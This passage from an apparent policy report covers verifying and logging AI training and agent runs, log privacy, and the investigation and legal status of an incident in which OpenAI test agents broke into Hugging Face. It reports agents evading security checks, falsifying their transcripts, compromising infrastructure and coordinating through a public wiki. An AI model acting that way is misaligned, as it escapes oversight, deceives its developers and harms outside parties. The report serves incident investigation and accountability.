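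A random draw decides which segments to check only after a hash of the saved data has been published, so the researcher can't prepare those segments specially. The checker confirms that the saved data match the hash, repeats the training steps and measures how far the resulting weights are from the recorded end weights. *SciCheck* compares this distance with how far the weights moved during the segment, which allows for rounding differences. *OVIG* (2026) similarly repeats training between saved states on a different device while keeping all other inputs the same.

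Suppose a run of 100,000 steps is divided into 200 segments of 500 steps, and a checker reruns ten segments chosen at random. This takes about 5% of the original computing time. If the laboratory gave false records for 60 segments, the checker has about a 97% chance of selecting at least one of them. If only one segment is false, the chance is 5%.

Repeating segments can therefore expose a record that was false from the beginning, which a hash chain can't do. But it works best for large deceptions. If someone added a few poisoned documents to one batch and left them out of the record, the checker probably wouldn't choose that segment to repeat. Even if the checker did, the effect on the weights might be too small to distinguish from rounding.

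Storing the checkpoints is affordable. A full checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model might take about a terabyte, assuming 14 bytes per parameter for the weights and optimizer state. Two hundred of them would cost around $4,000 a month at the earlier price of $20 per terabyte. *SciCheck* reduces this by deleting checkpoints that the random draw doesn't select. That is reasonable for a check made during training, but an incident investigator may need one particular segment months later.

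Investigators also need to confirm that the model they are examining is the one in the records. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a check that computes a small sketch of the final checkpoint's weights and looks for the matching code in the signed training transcript. The check then verifies the checkpoint's full hash and compares some sampled values. A model released after an extra, unrecorded round of training should fail.

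### Fingerprints for inference

A verifier can check inference by recomputing the model's internal states from the recorded text and comparing them with the originals. Saving all the originals would take far too much space, so Ong and colleagues designed TOPLOC to keep a small fingerprint of them instead.

TOPLOC uses the model's last layer, which produces a list of several thousand numbers for each token. Once every 32 tokens, it selects the 128 values furthest from zero, because rounding affects large values much less than small ones. It has to store each value and its position in the list, which would take six bytes per pair if stored directly, or 768 bytes in all.

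TOPLOC reduces this to 258 bytes by storing a polynomial. Just as one straight line passes through any two points, exactly one polynomial of degree 127 or less passes through 128 points with different positions. TOPLOC treats each position and value as a point and stores the polynomial's 128 coefficients at two bytes each, plus a two-byte number used to shorten the positions. To check the fingerprint, the verifier recomputes the last layer, finds its 128 largest values and compares them with the polynomial's values at those positions.

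The fingerprint takes about eight bytes per token, twice as much space as the text. If a model wrote all 5 million tokens of a long run, the fingerprints would take about 40 MB. The full output of one layer of the 80-layer model in the earlier example would take about 2,000 times as much space as the fingerprints. The check is faster than the original inference because the verifier already has the whole text and can process many tokens at once.

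Ong and colleagues tested whether TOPLOC could distinguish rounding differences from real changes. They generated 512 tokens for each of 400 prompts with three models, and checked the results on different types and numbers of GPUs. They also tried different versions of the software for one part of the calculation. The table shows how many of the 128 values differed in their exponent, roughly their order of magnitude. TOPLOC rejects a result if more than 38 differ.

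| Comparison | Values with a different exponent, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model on different GPUs | At most 20 |
| Same model with different software | At most 28 |
| Same model with a changed prompt | At least 67 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

These tests produced no errors, and the gap between 28 and 67 is reassuring, but the changes tested were fairly large. Ong and colleagues warn that minor edits to the prompt or slight changes to the weights would be much harder to detect. In early experiments, they also found only a small margin between two common levels of numerical precision. A lab investigating whether someone had slightly altered a model might therefore get no clear answer.

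TOPLOC also doesn't check how the software chose each token from the model's predictions. *DiFR* (2025) covers this step. It needs the log to include the random seed, but the provider doesn't have to change its inference software. It can reliably detect a wrongly configured model from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. A long agent run contains far more than that, but a single short answer doesn't. A second version compares internal states and can detect small changes from as few as one token. Like TOPLOC, it needs extra data from the original run.

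Cryptographic proofs could in principle give stronger guarantees, but they are still too slow. Ong and colleagues cite zkLLM, which takes 986 seconds to create a proof for a single token from a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a proof for a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days.

All these methods verify what the model computed from a given text, but not whether the text was true. If a tool returned a false result and the model read it, the fingerprint will still match. To find out what the tool call actually did, an investigator needs a record from somewhere the agent couldn't control, such as the log of the server the call contacted.

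## Whose secrets are in the log, and who may read it?

The record of a single agent run can contain the secrets of at least six parties. Whoever stores a part of that record normally decides who may read it, even when the secrets belong to someone else. An outside server's log, for example, usually belongs to another company, which may have good reasons not to share it. Leaving out the text of messages protects secrets only partly, because file names, times and token counts can reveal a lot.

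### Six parties with a stake in one run

Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to handle claims. The agent runs on a cluster the insurer rents from a cloud provider. It calls an AI lab's model, which runs on GPUs the lab rents from the same provider. A woman submits a claim with a letter from her doctor. The agent reads the letter, emails the clinic to check a date, and recommends a payment, which an employee approves.

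| Party | What the full record would reveal about it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory (model developer) | The model's raw reasoning, the scores of its safety filters, how fast the model runs | The model's inputs and outputs, the filter scores |
| Cloud provider | Faults, spare capacity, how it divides machines among customers | Billing, power and network records |
| Insurer (business customer) | Its rules for rejecting claims, how many claims it handles | The agent's own log, including tool calls |
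| Claimant (end user) | Her name, illness and finances | Her copies of what she sent |
| The insurer's staff | Who launched the agent, who approved the payment and how long they spent on it | Usually nothing |
| Clinic (outsider) | That the claimant is its patient, and what it wrote back | Its own email records |

The claimant has the most to lose but almost no control. The clinic has no contract with the insurer or the laboratory, and may not know that an agent wrote the email.

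Staff have reason to worry too. If the log shows that an employee approved a payment after four seconds, an investigator learns that nobody really checked it, but a manager could use the same field to measure how fast people work. Employees who expect to be monitored this way may stop putting their doubts in writing, and investigators would lose some of the most useful evidence about why a warning failed.

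Suppose the agent attaches another patient's letter to its email. To find out why, an investigator needs the insurer's system prompt, the laboratory's record of the model's reasoning and the clinic's copy of the email. Each organization has a good reason to refuse, and any one refusal can hold up the investigation.

Outsiders' secrets also limit what the public learns. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack leaves out some of the search terms OpenAI used to find relevant transcripts, because they named outside services not yet publicly connected with the incident. This spares those companies bad publicity, but customers can't tell from the report whether the agents used or attacked a service they rely on.

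### What a cloud provider can already see

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used interviews and the privacy policies of six cloud providers to find out what data such companies collect. They also considered how easily a customer could falsify each kind.

| Kind of data | Does the provider collect it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer: name, payment details, network addresses, login times | Yes | Much of it |
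| Billing: type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster: power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, by changing the program and probably slowing it down |
| Single machine: how busy each GPU and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, in the same way |
| Program: code, data, training settings | No | Does not apply |

In the insurance example, the provider could confirm when the insurer's machines were running and roughly how much data left them, but could not tell an investigator which letter the agent had attached. It would need to open the insurer's data to find that out, and providers open customer data only with permission, to keep the cluster working, or when the law compels them.

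Heim and colleagues reject giving providers general access to customers' code and data. They suggest that regulators could get high-level usage figures on request, while the provider keeps more detailed records confidential unless someone needs them for enforcement or legal proceedings. This division is sensible for finding out who trained a very large model, but it would help much less with an agent incident, where the important facts are usually in the text the agent read or wrote.

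### Secrets in records without any text

Heim and colleagues warn that some usage records could also expose details of a customer's work. They describe classifiers trained on technical records of more than 3,000 jobs that could tell ten types of model apart with 95% accuracy. The researchers had mostly run those jobs themselves, so real customers' jobs would probably be harder to tell apart.

A competitor could also estimate the size of a model from a performance log. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the number of parameters is roughly

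N ≈ G × R × u × t / (6 × T),

where G is the number of GPUs, R is each GPU's top speed, u is the share of that speed the job achieves, t is the step time and T is the number of tokens per step. Suppose the log shows 1,024 GPUs that can each do 10^15 operations per second, a step time of 10 seconds and 4 million tokens per step. If the job achieves 40% of the top speed, the model has about 171 billion parameters. A competitor who knows only that the share is between 30% and 50% still gets a range of 128 to 213 billion. (If the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many do, the formula gives that smaller number.)

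Labs take this kind of leak seriously. OpenAI had METR remove figures related to transcript length, and even part of one agent's name, to protect its intellectual property.

Token counts can also reveal private information about an end user. Suppose a clinic's chatbot uses 6 tokens to tell a patient that a test was negative and 300 to explain a positive result. Anyone who can see patients' account names and token counts can work out who tested positive.

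File names are often the easiest secrets to read in a log. The name of each Darshan log normally includes the username and program name, according to the manual for Darshan's analysis tools. The file paths inside the log can reveal much more. Anyone who sees a path such as "/projects/merger-with-acme/offer.dat" learns of a planned merger without opening the file.

### How Darshan disguises names

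Argonne's staff had to deal with this problem before they could publish logs from their Polaris supercomputer. Only system administrators and the user who ran a job can read its original log. For the public copy, Snyder and colleagues rename each log using the job ID and a random part, then hash the user's ID, the command line and the file paths into numbers. This takes well under a minute for a typical day's logs. By June 2025, the public collection held more than 1.2 million logs, according to Carns's (2025) *announcement* to Darshan's users.

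The disguise deliberately keeps the first part of each path, which identifies the storage system, so "/eagle/merger/offer.dat" might become "/eagle/2718281828". Snyder (2016) posted the code for this in a notice to Darshan's developers titled *4 commits*. Before that change, the whole path became a number, so readers couldn't tell which storage system a job had used.

Each name also maps to the same number throughout the collection, so researchers can group one person's jobs. That is how they found that a single user produced most of the traffic through one file interface. The job ID is unchanged so that readers can match each log with Argonne's public scheduling records.

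These choices make the data far more useful, but they also link each person's jobs together. If a scientist posts an error message containing a job ID online, anyone can look up that job, find the number that stands for the scientist, and use it to find all of that scientist's other jobs in the collection.

### Guessing a disguised name

A plain hash does not hide a name that people can guess. Suppose a hospital names its data files after diseases and replaces each name in its log with a code. It uses the toy hash from the previous section, with each letter converted to its place in the alphabet. For HIV, the letters are 8, 9 and 22. The first step gives 37 × (0 + 8) = 296. The second gives 37 × (296 + 9) = 11,285, shortened to 285. The third gives 37 × (285 + 22) = 11,359, shortened to 359, which is the code recorded in the log.

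A curious reader can hash a list of diseases and look for a match:

| Guess | Code without a key | Code with the key 512 |
|---|---|---|
| ALS | 784 | 120 |
| FLU | 123 | 459 |
| HIV | 359 | 695 |
| HPV | 942 | 278 |

She finds 359 next to HIV. A stronger hash such as SHA-256 wouldn't stop her, because a computer can hash ten million likely names in seconds.

A secret key does stop her. If the hospital starts the calculation from a secret 512 instead of 0, the log contains 695, which doesn't match any code she can compute without the key. The toy version is still weak because this key adds 336 to every code (dropping the thousands), so if she knew which code belonged to one name, she could work out the rest. HMAC, a standard way of combining a key with a real hash, doesn't have this flaw.

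The key also has to be long. In Darshan's 2016 code, the key is an integer with about 4.3 billion possible values. Someone who knew the real names of a few files could find the right key by trying every value, which would take 43 seconds on a computer that tests 100 million a second. The disguised names are numbers of the same length, so among 20 million different names, about 47,000 pairs would share a number by chance, and an investigator could mistake one file for another.

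Darshan's file identifiers may be a second leak. Each is a 64-bit hash of the file's path, which Darshan uses to match counters with names. The 2016 code sets the identifier aside before it replaces the name. If the published log still contains the identifier, a reader might be able to test guessed paths against it without the key. Anyone who disguises a log should therefore check names and every field derived from them.

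Whoever holds the key can test guesses, so the people who read the disguised log shouldn't have it. An investigator who wants to know whether a run opened a certain file can give the file's name to the key holder, get back its code and search the log for that code. If the key holder works for the hospital, the hospital could refuse or supply a wrong code. An outside key holder avoids that problem, but it shouldn't also receive the log. Destroying the key protects patients best. Investigators could still see that two runs had opened the same file, but they could probably never confirm which file it was.

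Long random secrets can be hashed without a key, because nobody can try every possible value. Two companies can compare plain hashes of stolen 40-character credentials without revealing them to each other. OpenAI and Hugging Face could have used this method to check whether they had the same incident.

### When the provider keeps no text

Some customers of OpenAI and Anthropic have agreements under which the lab stores none of their text. The agreement's definition of content determines what an investigator can still find out. That definition might cover only prompts and answers, or it might also cover uploaded files, filter scores and any model-written description of the text.

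Suppose the insurer has an agreement of this kind, and the clinic complains about the wrong patient's letter three weeks later.

| Question | Can the laboratory still answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did the insurer's account call the model at that time? | Yes, from billing records |
| Which version answered, and how many tokens did it use? | Yes, if the laboratory keeps a summary record |
| Did a safety filter object? | Only if the agreement allows it to keep the scores |
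| What did the agent read and write? | No, but the insurer may have a copy |
| Why did the model choose that letter? | No, and the insurer may never have received the full reasoning |

An agreement that limits what the laboratory stores need not prevent the customer from keeping its own transcripts. These are useful if the insurer wants to know what went wrong, but they are poor evidence if the insurer is the suspect, because it then holds the only copy of the text and has a reason to change it.

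The laboratory could keep a sealed receipt for each request, which would let it verify a transcript later without storing the text. It would generate a random number, hash it together with the text, send the number to the customer, and then delete everything but the 32-byte hash. If the insurer later produced a transcript and the random number, the laboratory could confirm that the text was genuine. The laboratory couldn't test guesses about the text, because it would no longer have the number. A million requests a day would add 32 MB of hashes to the log daily. The insurer could still refuse to produce the transcript, but it couldn't pass off an altered one as the original.

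An agreement not to store text can still allow live monitoring, but if a filter misses something, nobody at the laboratory can go back and read the text.

### The terms that METR and Redwood accepted

When investigators need the text itself, its owner can set conditions. OpenAI reached an agreement with METR and Redwood Research on 29 July 2026, the day their first visit began. It limited the investigation to seven questions:

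1. Which models took part, and were any of them not intended for release?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the main steps of the attack?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did this change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they did?
6. How did they work together?
7. Did the design of the ExploitGym test contribute?

The first six resemble questions METR had proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out three other topics from METR's proposal: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

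According to The Indian Express, the researchers could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR also had no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and says its own researchers can't use it either. That is a reasonable precaution with a dangerous model, but it prevented METR from testing, for example, whether the agents would have attacked Hugging Face if they had known that nobody was checking for cheating.

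OpenAI also had some control over what the public could read. METR and Redwood could describe the general terms of their access, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. Readers can't check a paraphrase against the original, which matters when the dispute is about what an agent intended.

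As a useful protection, METR could tell readers if OpenAI insisted on hiding something important, without revealing what it was. METR states at the start of its report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text marks a removal. One marked removal covers how the main model was trained and used, which readers would need to know to judge how likely the problem is to recur.

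METR thinks the arrangement sets an excellent precedent. OpenAI brought in outsiders during its own investigation, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice when they found gaps. METR took no payment apart from free API credits. It stands by its conclusions, but admits in a footnote that it knew a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

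One critic was Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood, which employs one of the three investigators. He told reporters that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, "and arguably not even the most important parts".

He considers the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

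Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, rejects secrecy as an excuse. She argues that AI companies can allow outsiders access because outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. Some online commenters said the investigation wasn't independent, since OpenAI could redact the report, paid for the computing and would decide whether to invite the investigators again.

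METR showed independence by contradicting OpenAI about the agents' motives and reporting falsified transcripts that are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account. But the critics are right about the scope, which is the more serious limit, because investigators who can flag a redaction still can't report findings on a question they weren't allowed to study. The second and third visits also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Without them, METR would have published conclusions drawn from about 30% of the relevant activity.

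### What each privacy remedy costs an investigator

| Remedy | Example | What the investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping fields | Leave out the outside addresses | Any way to find the runs that contacted a victim |
| Aggregation | Keep only daily totals for each team | The link to a particular run |
| Added noise | Change each count by a random amount | Small incidents |
| Short retention | Delete the text after 30 days | Evidence of anything discovered later |
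| Trusted third party | An outside body holds the key to the log | Time, and control over access |
| Reading on the owner's premises | Study the transcripts in the laboratory's offices | Time, and the free choice of tools |

Aggregation hides the runs investigators look for. If 10,000 runs each send out 2 MB in a day, the total is 20 GB. If one of them also sends out 50 MB of stolen data, the total rises by 0.25%, which nobody would notice.

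Noise has a similar effect. Suppose a laboratory publishes how many runs contacted each outside service, after adding a random number that is usually between −40 and 40 to each count. A true count of 700 would usually appear as 660 to 740, which is accurate enough. But a count of 3 could appear as anything from −37 to 43, so readers couldn't distinguish it from zero.

These two methods therefore suit published statistics but not the only copy of a log. Argonne's approach is better because Argonne keeps the full originals under restricted access and publishes a disguised copy.

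Splitting the key to an encrypted log would be safer than giving it to a single third party. For example, the laboratory, an auditor and a representative of its customers could each hold a share, with any two shares enough to open the log. The laboratory then couldn't read customers' old transcripts or block an investigation on its own. However, collecting two shares would delay access, which matters while an attack is still going on, and nobody could open the log if two of the three lost their shares.

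Reading the log on the owner's premises keeps the record complete but makes investigators dependent on the owner. According to The Indian Express, the METR team stayed at OpenAI's offices until ten each night and did not understand the complex way the agents had organised themselves until the last day. The safety filters on GPT-5.6 Sol also hindered analysis of a cyberattack until OpenAI provided a version without them.

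Chips that prove facts about a run without revealing its contents may eventually offer another option. Heim and colleagues describe one version, "confidential computing", but as of 2024 nobody had fully tested it for this use in everyday operation. It is promising for routine questions that a regulator can write down in advance, but less so for incident investigations, because investigators often don't know what to ask until they have read the transcripts.

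Split keys and on-site reading are the best of these remedies for serious incidents, because they restrict who can read the record without altering its contents.

### The log as a target for theft

A strong objection to keeping detailed logs is that someone may steal them. A lab's transcripts can contain customers' private documents, working passwords and descriptions of unpatched security flaws. The model's raw reasoning could also help a competitor train a copy of it. Without the log, a thief would have to collect all this from many systems.

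An AI agent might steal the logs. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted records of other agents' attempts, so a store of old transcripts from the same test would have been very attractive to them.

Heim and colleagues judged that cloud providers' ordinary security is good enough against most opportunistic attackers if the customer also follows good practice, but almost certainly inadequate against government-backed expert groups. A laboratory that stores its logs on a rented cluster should therefore assume that a determined attacker could reach them.

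The objection is much weaker against summary records. A thief who stole a million of them would learn which services the runs had contacted and who had launched them, which is embarrassing and perhaps commercially useful, but would get no passwords or medical letters. To limit the damage from stolen transcripts, the laboratory can have the recorder replace each password or access key with its hash before writing the entry. A thief can't log in with the hash of a long random key, but investigators can still use it to find every run that had the same key. Short passwords need a keyed hash, because a thief could recover them from an ordinary hash by guessing.

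The laboratory can also encrypt older transcripts and keep the keys on a separate system, so that an intruder who copies the files can't read them. Finally, each time someone opens a transcript, the laboratory should record who opened it, when, and whether they had permission, as cloud providers already do when their employees access customer data. This access record needs the same protection as the log, because a thief who can erase it can hide the theft.

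## What does the law require to be logged, kept or deleted?

As of December 2026, neither EU rules nor the AI safety laws of California and New York require a laboratory to log every training run, evaluation and agent run. From December 2027, the EU will require automatic logs for certain sensitive uses of AI. The rules for the largest models mainly concern what a company must report after an incident. Privacy law limits how long a company may keep the records it would need to write that report.

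### The EU's logging duty for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act's logging rules depend on what a system is for. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and safety components of certain products. *Article 12* says that these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people monitor a system in use and notice when it becomes dangerous or changes substantially.

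Article 12 leaves the format and most of the contents of logs open. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. Apart from the matched image, these details would fit in a small summary record.

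Under Article 19 of the EU AI Act, the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) must keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Six months would have been long enough for the Hugging Face investigation, which needed records up to 91 days old. But these articles don't cover research models.

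These articles may not cover the insurer in the previous section either. Annex III includes AI that assesses risks or sets prices for life and health insurance, but an agent that handles claims probably falls outside it. If the insurer used the agent to set health premiums, it would have to keep its log of the agent's tool calls. The laboratory that supplied the model might still have no duty under these articles to keep the model's reasoning, because it would be neither the provider nor the deployer of the pricing system.

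*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors isn't enough to comply when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from how people delegate work to a system and supervise it. On this view, the insurer would also need to record that its employee approved a payment after four seconds. That is a reasonable reading of Article 12's purpose, but its text mentions such records only for biometric identification.

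After a serious incident, Article 73 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. This would not have stopped OpenAI from replacing its damaged software store in July, because the store wasn't a high-risk system.

The logging duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the regulation's introduction, this was because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

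### Incident reports for the largest models

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, Article 55(1)(c) says their providers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

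The Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that an attacker abandons without doing damage might therefore not qualify.

The Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply, is more specific. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. It sets these deadlines for a first report:

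| Incident | Time after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports should explain the chain of events and the root cause as far as the company knows them.

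artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives retention periods of at least five years for reports and ten years for detailed records of safety and risk management. These periods sound generous, but they don't require a company to keep the original transcripts of every run.

### Does the July attack fall under these rules?

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this probably leaves the attack outside the reporting rules. The main model was unreleased, the evaluation was internal, and the duties in Article 55(1)(c) apply to providers of models already on the market. He calls the gap structural because developers run their most demanding capability tests before release.

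A Commission official agreed that the Act doesn't apply during testing, but said that it does once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, according to remarks that Punto Informatico relays from Euronews. This rule would be sensible, but it is hard to find in the text, because Article 2(8) depends on when an activity takes place, not on whom it affects.

The exemption doesn't cover tests under real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out. That exception doesn't seem to apply to the agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The Act defines such a test as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather reliable data, and OpenAI didn't plan a trial on Hugging Face's servers.

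A stronger argument relies on the duty to assess risk rather than the duty to report. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*) that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55(1)(b) partly supports this, because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. OpenAI's lawyers could still reply that Article 2(8) excludes an unreleased model from the whole Act. If this argument succeeded, the Commission could penalise poor risk assessment without establishing that OpenAI had to report the attack.

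The answer may also differ between the two models involved. About 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had already placed that model on the EU market by 11 July, it would find it harder to rely on the exemption for those agents. An investigator would then need to know which model produced each action, so answering the legal question could depend on whether the log recorded the exact model version.

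### What the companies reported in practice

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had also filed an incident report about a separate case. In that case, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for developers, as a message board from 11 May to 2 July. Four outside researchers attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents.

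Even with these reports, the Commission lacked a full picture. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in November that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office had just asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe.

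A company can answer those questions only if it kept records of runs that nobody had considered suspicious. Anthropic, for example, went back through more than 140,000 evaluation runs and found three incidents, according to Hardwareluxx. A small random sample of those runs would probably have missed all three.

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can demand documents and, if they are insufficient, evaluate a model itself. The Commission has had these powers only since 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reports that both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, and that a violation could cost a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission had not found a violation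 by early December, when Bloomberg reported that it planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January.

### State laws in the United States

The three state laws rely mainly on published policies, incident reports and audits.

| Law | What it requires | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety policies, incident reports and regular summaries of risks from internal use of models | In force since 1 January 2026; incident reports within 15 days of discovery |
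| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety policies and incident reports | In force from 1 January 2027; incident reports within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits | From 2028 |

California's law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The 15-day limit drops to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. Like the retention periods in the EU's Code, this requirement covers documents about safety rather than logs of what happened.

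It isn't clear that California's law would have required a report on the July attack. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control over a model only if this causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents evaded automated security checks and falsified parts of their transcripts, which may well count as deception, but lawyers could dispute whether it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

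If all these rules had applied and the clock had started on 20 July, when OpenAI found the Hugging Face credentials, a report would have been due on 23 July in New York, on 25 July under the EU's Code and on 4 August in California. None of those deadlines would have left time for a full investigation. METR didn't begin its first visit until 29 July. An early report therefore has to rely on records that staff can search quickly, such as the summary records described earlier.

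Illinois' audits could influence everyday logging more than either reporting law, because auditors would need records from ordinary runs too. But this will depend on how closely the auditors check what companies tell them.

American authorities can also use general legal powers. By the end of August, 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve its documents and Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. It also reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish traces of what their engineers asked and what the agents did.

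A preservation demand can protect only records that still exist. Once a party should expect a lawsuit, federal courts can already penalise it for failing to take reasonable steps to save electronic records. The duty to save records would probably have applied to OpenAI by 20 July, but would not have covered anything it had routinely deleted earlier.

### Duties to delete

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, including when a company outside the EU offers them a service. Article 5 allows a company to hold only the personal data necessary for its stated purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs it. The company normally has one month to respond to an erasure request.

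These rules apply to small records as well as transcripts. "User 1184" in the earlier sample record is personal data if the laboratory can look up who that is. Replacing the number with a keyed hash reduces the risk, but the GDPR still applies to the record as long as the laboratory has the key.

The GDPR doesn't prohibit keeping logs for incident investigation. A company can rely on its legitimate interest in security if that interest outweighs the effect on the people concerned. The possibility of a future incident is a poor reason for any particular retention period, because it would justify keeping everything forever. The time taken to discover past incidents is a much better basis. The examples in this report took 10, 22 and 91 days to discover, which supports keeping transcripts for several months but not for ten years. The company could keep summary records longer if it removed the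 names of customers and staff after the first few months.

The AI Act and the GDPR both have exceptions for other laws, which leaves some uncertainty about how long logs must be kept. Article 19 of the AI Act sets a six-month minimum "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data protection law. The GDPR lets a company refuse to erase data that EU or national law requires it to keep. The sensible way to comply with both is probably to keep the log for six months but put as little personal information in it as possible.

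The penalties also give companies a reason to be cautious about keeping data. A company that breaks the GDPR's basic principles risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, compared with 3% or €15 million for failing to keep a high-risk system's logs. This could change, because the EU is negotiating a separate package on data and cybersecurity, which the law firm Freshfields expected to be agreed in the first half of 2027.

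### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

In a copyright case, a court required OpenAI to keep text that its users wanted deleted. The New York Times had sued the company for using its articles to train models, and wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence that the system reproduced its journalism. The newspaper argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around its paywall might be especially likely to delete their conversations.

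On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice. The order covered conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete, which it normally removed within 30 days. OpenAI objected that the order was far too broad and conflicted with its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

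The order covered ChatGPT's free and ordinary paid versions and most business use of OpenAI's models through its API. According to OpenAI, it didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for universities, or customers with an agreement that OpenAI would store none of their text. Ordinary users who deleted their chats therefore had less protection than these exempt customers.

Keeping deleted conversations was especially hard to justify for European users, because the GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member-state law, not an American court order. OpenAI had a better argument under the exception for data needed for legal claims, but it would have been hard to show that it needed every deleted conversation, since the vast majority had nothing to do with the newspaper.

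OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days, and the court confirmed this in October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved under the order and continue preserving data from accounts the newspaper had identified.

This order would be a poor model for preserving evidence of AI incidents. It came from a copyright dispute, required the company to keep an enormous amount of irrelevant private text, and left out many of the business customers most likely to run agents. A narrower order could name the relevant runs, accounts and dates, but only if the company had an index of its runs to identify them.

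Logs that a company keeps for safety can become evidence in an unrelated case. Later in the same litigation, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. A laboratory's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer short retention periods, even when its safety staff want to keep transcripts longer. Legislators could reduce this conflict by limiting the use of incident logs in other lawsuits, but that would deprive some people of evidence they need for legitimate claims.
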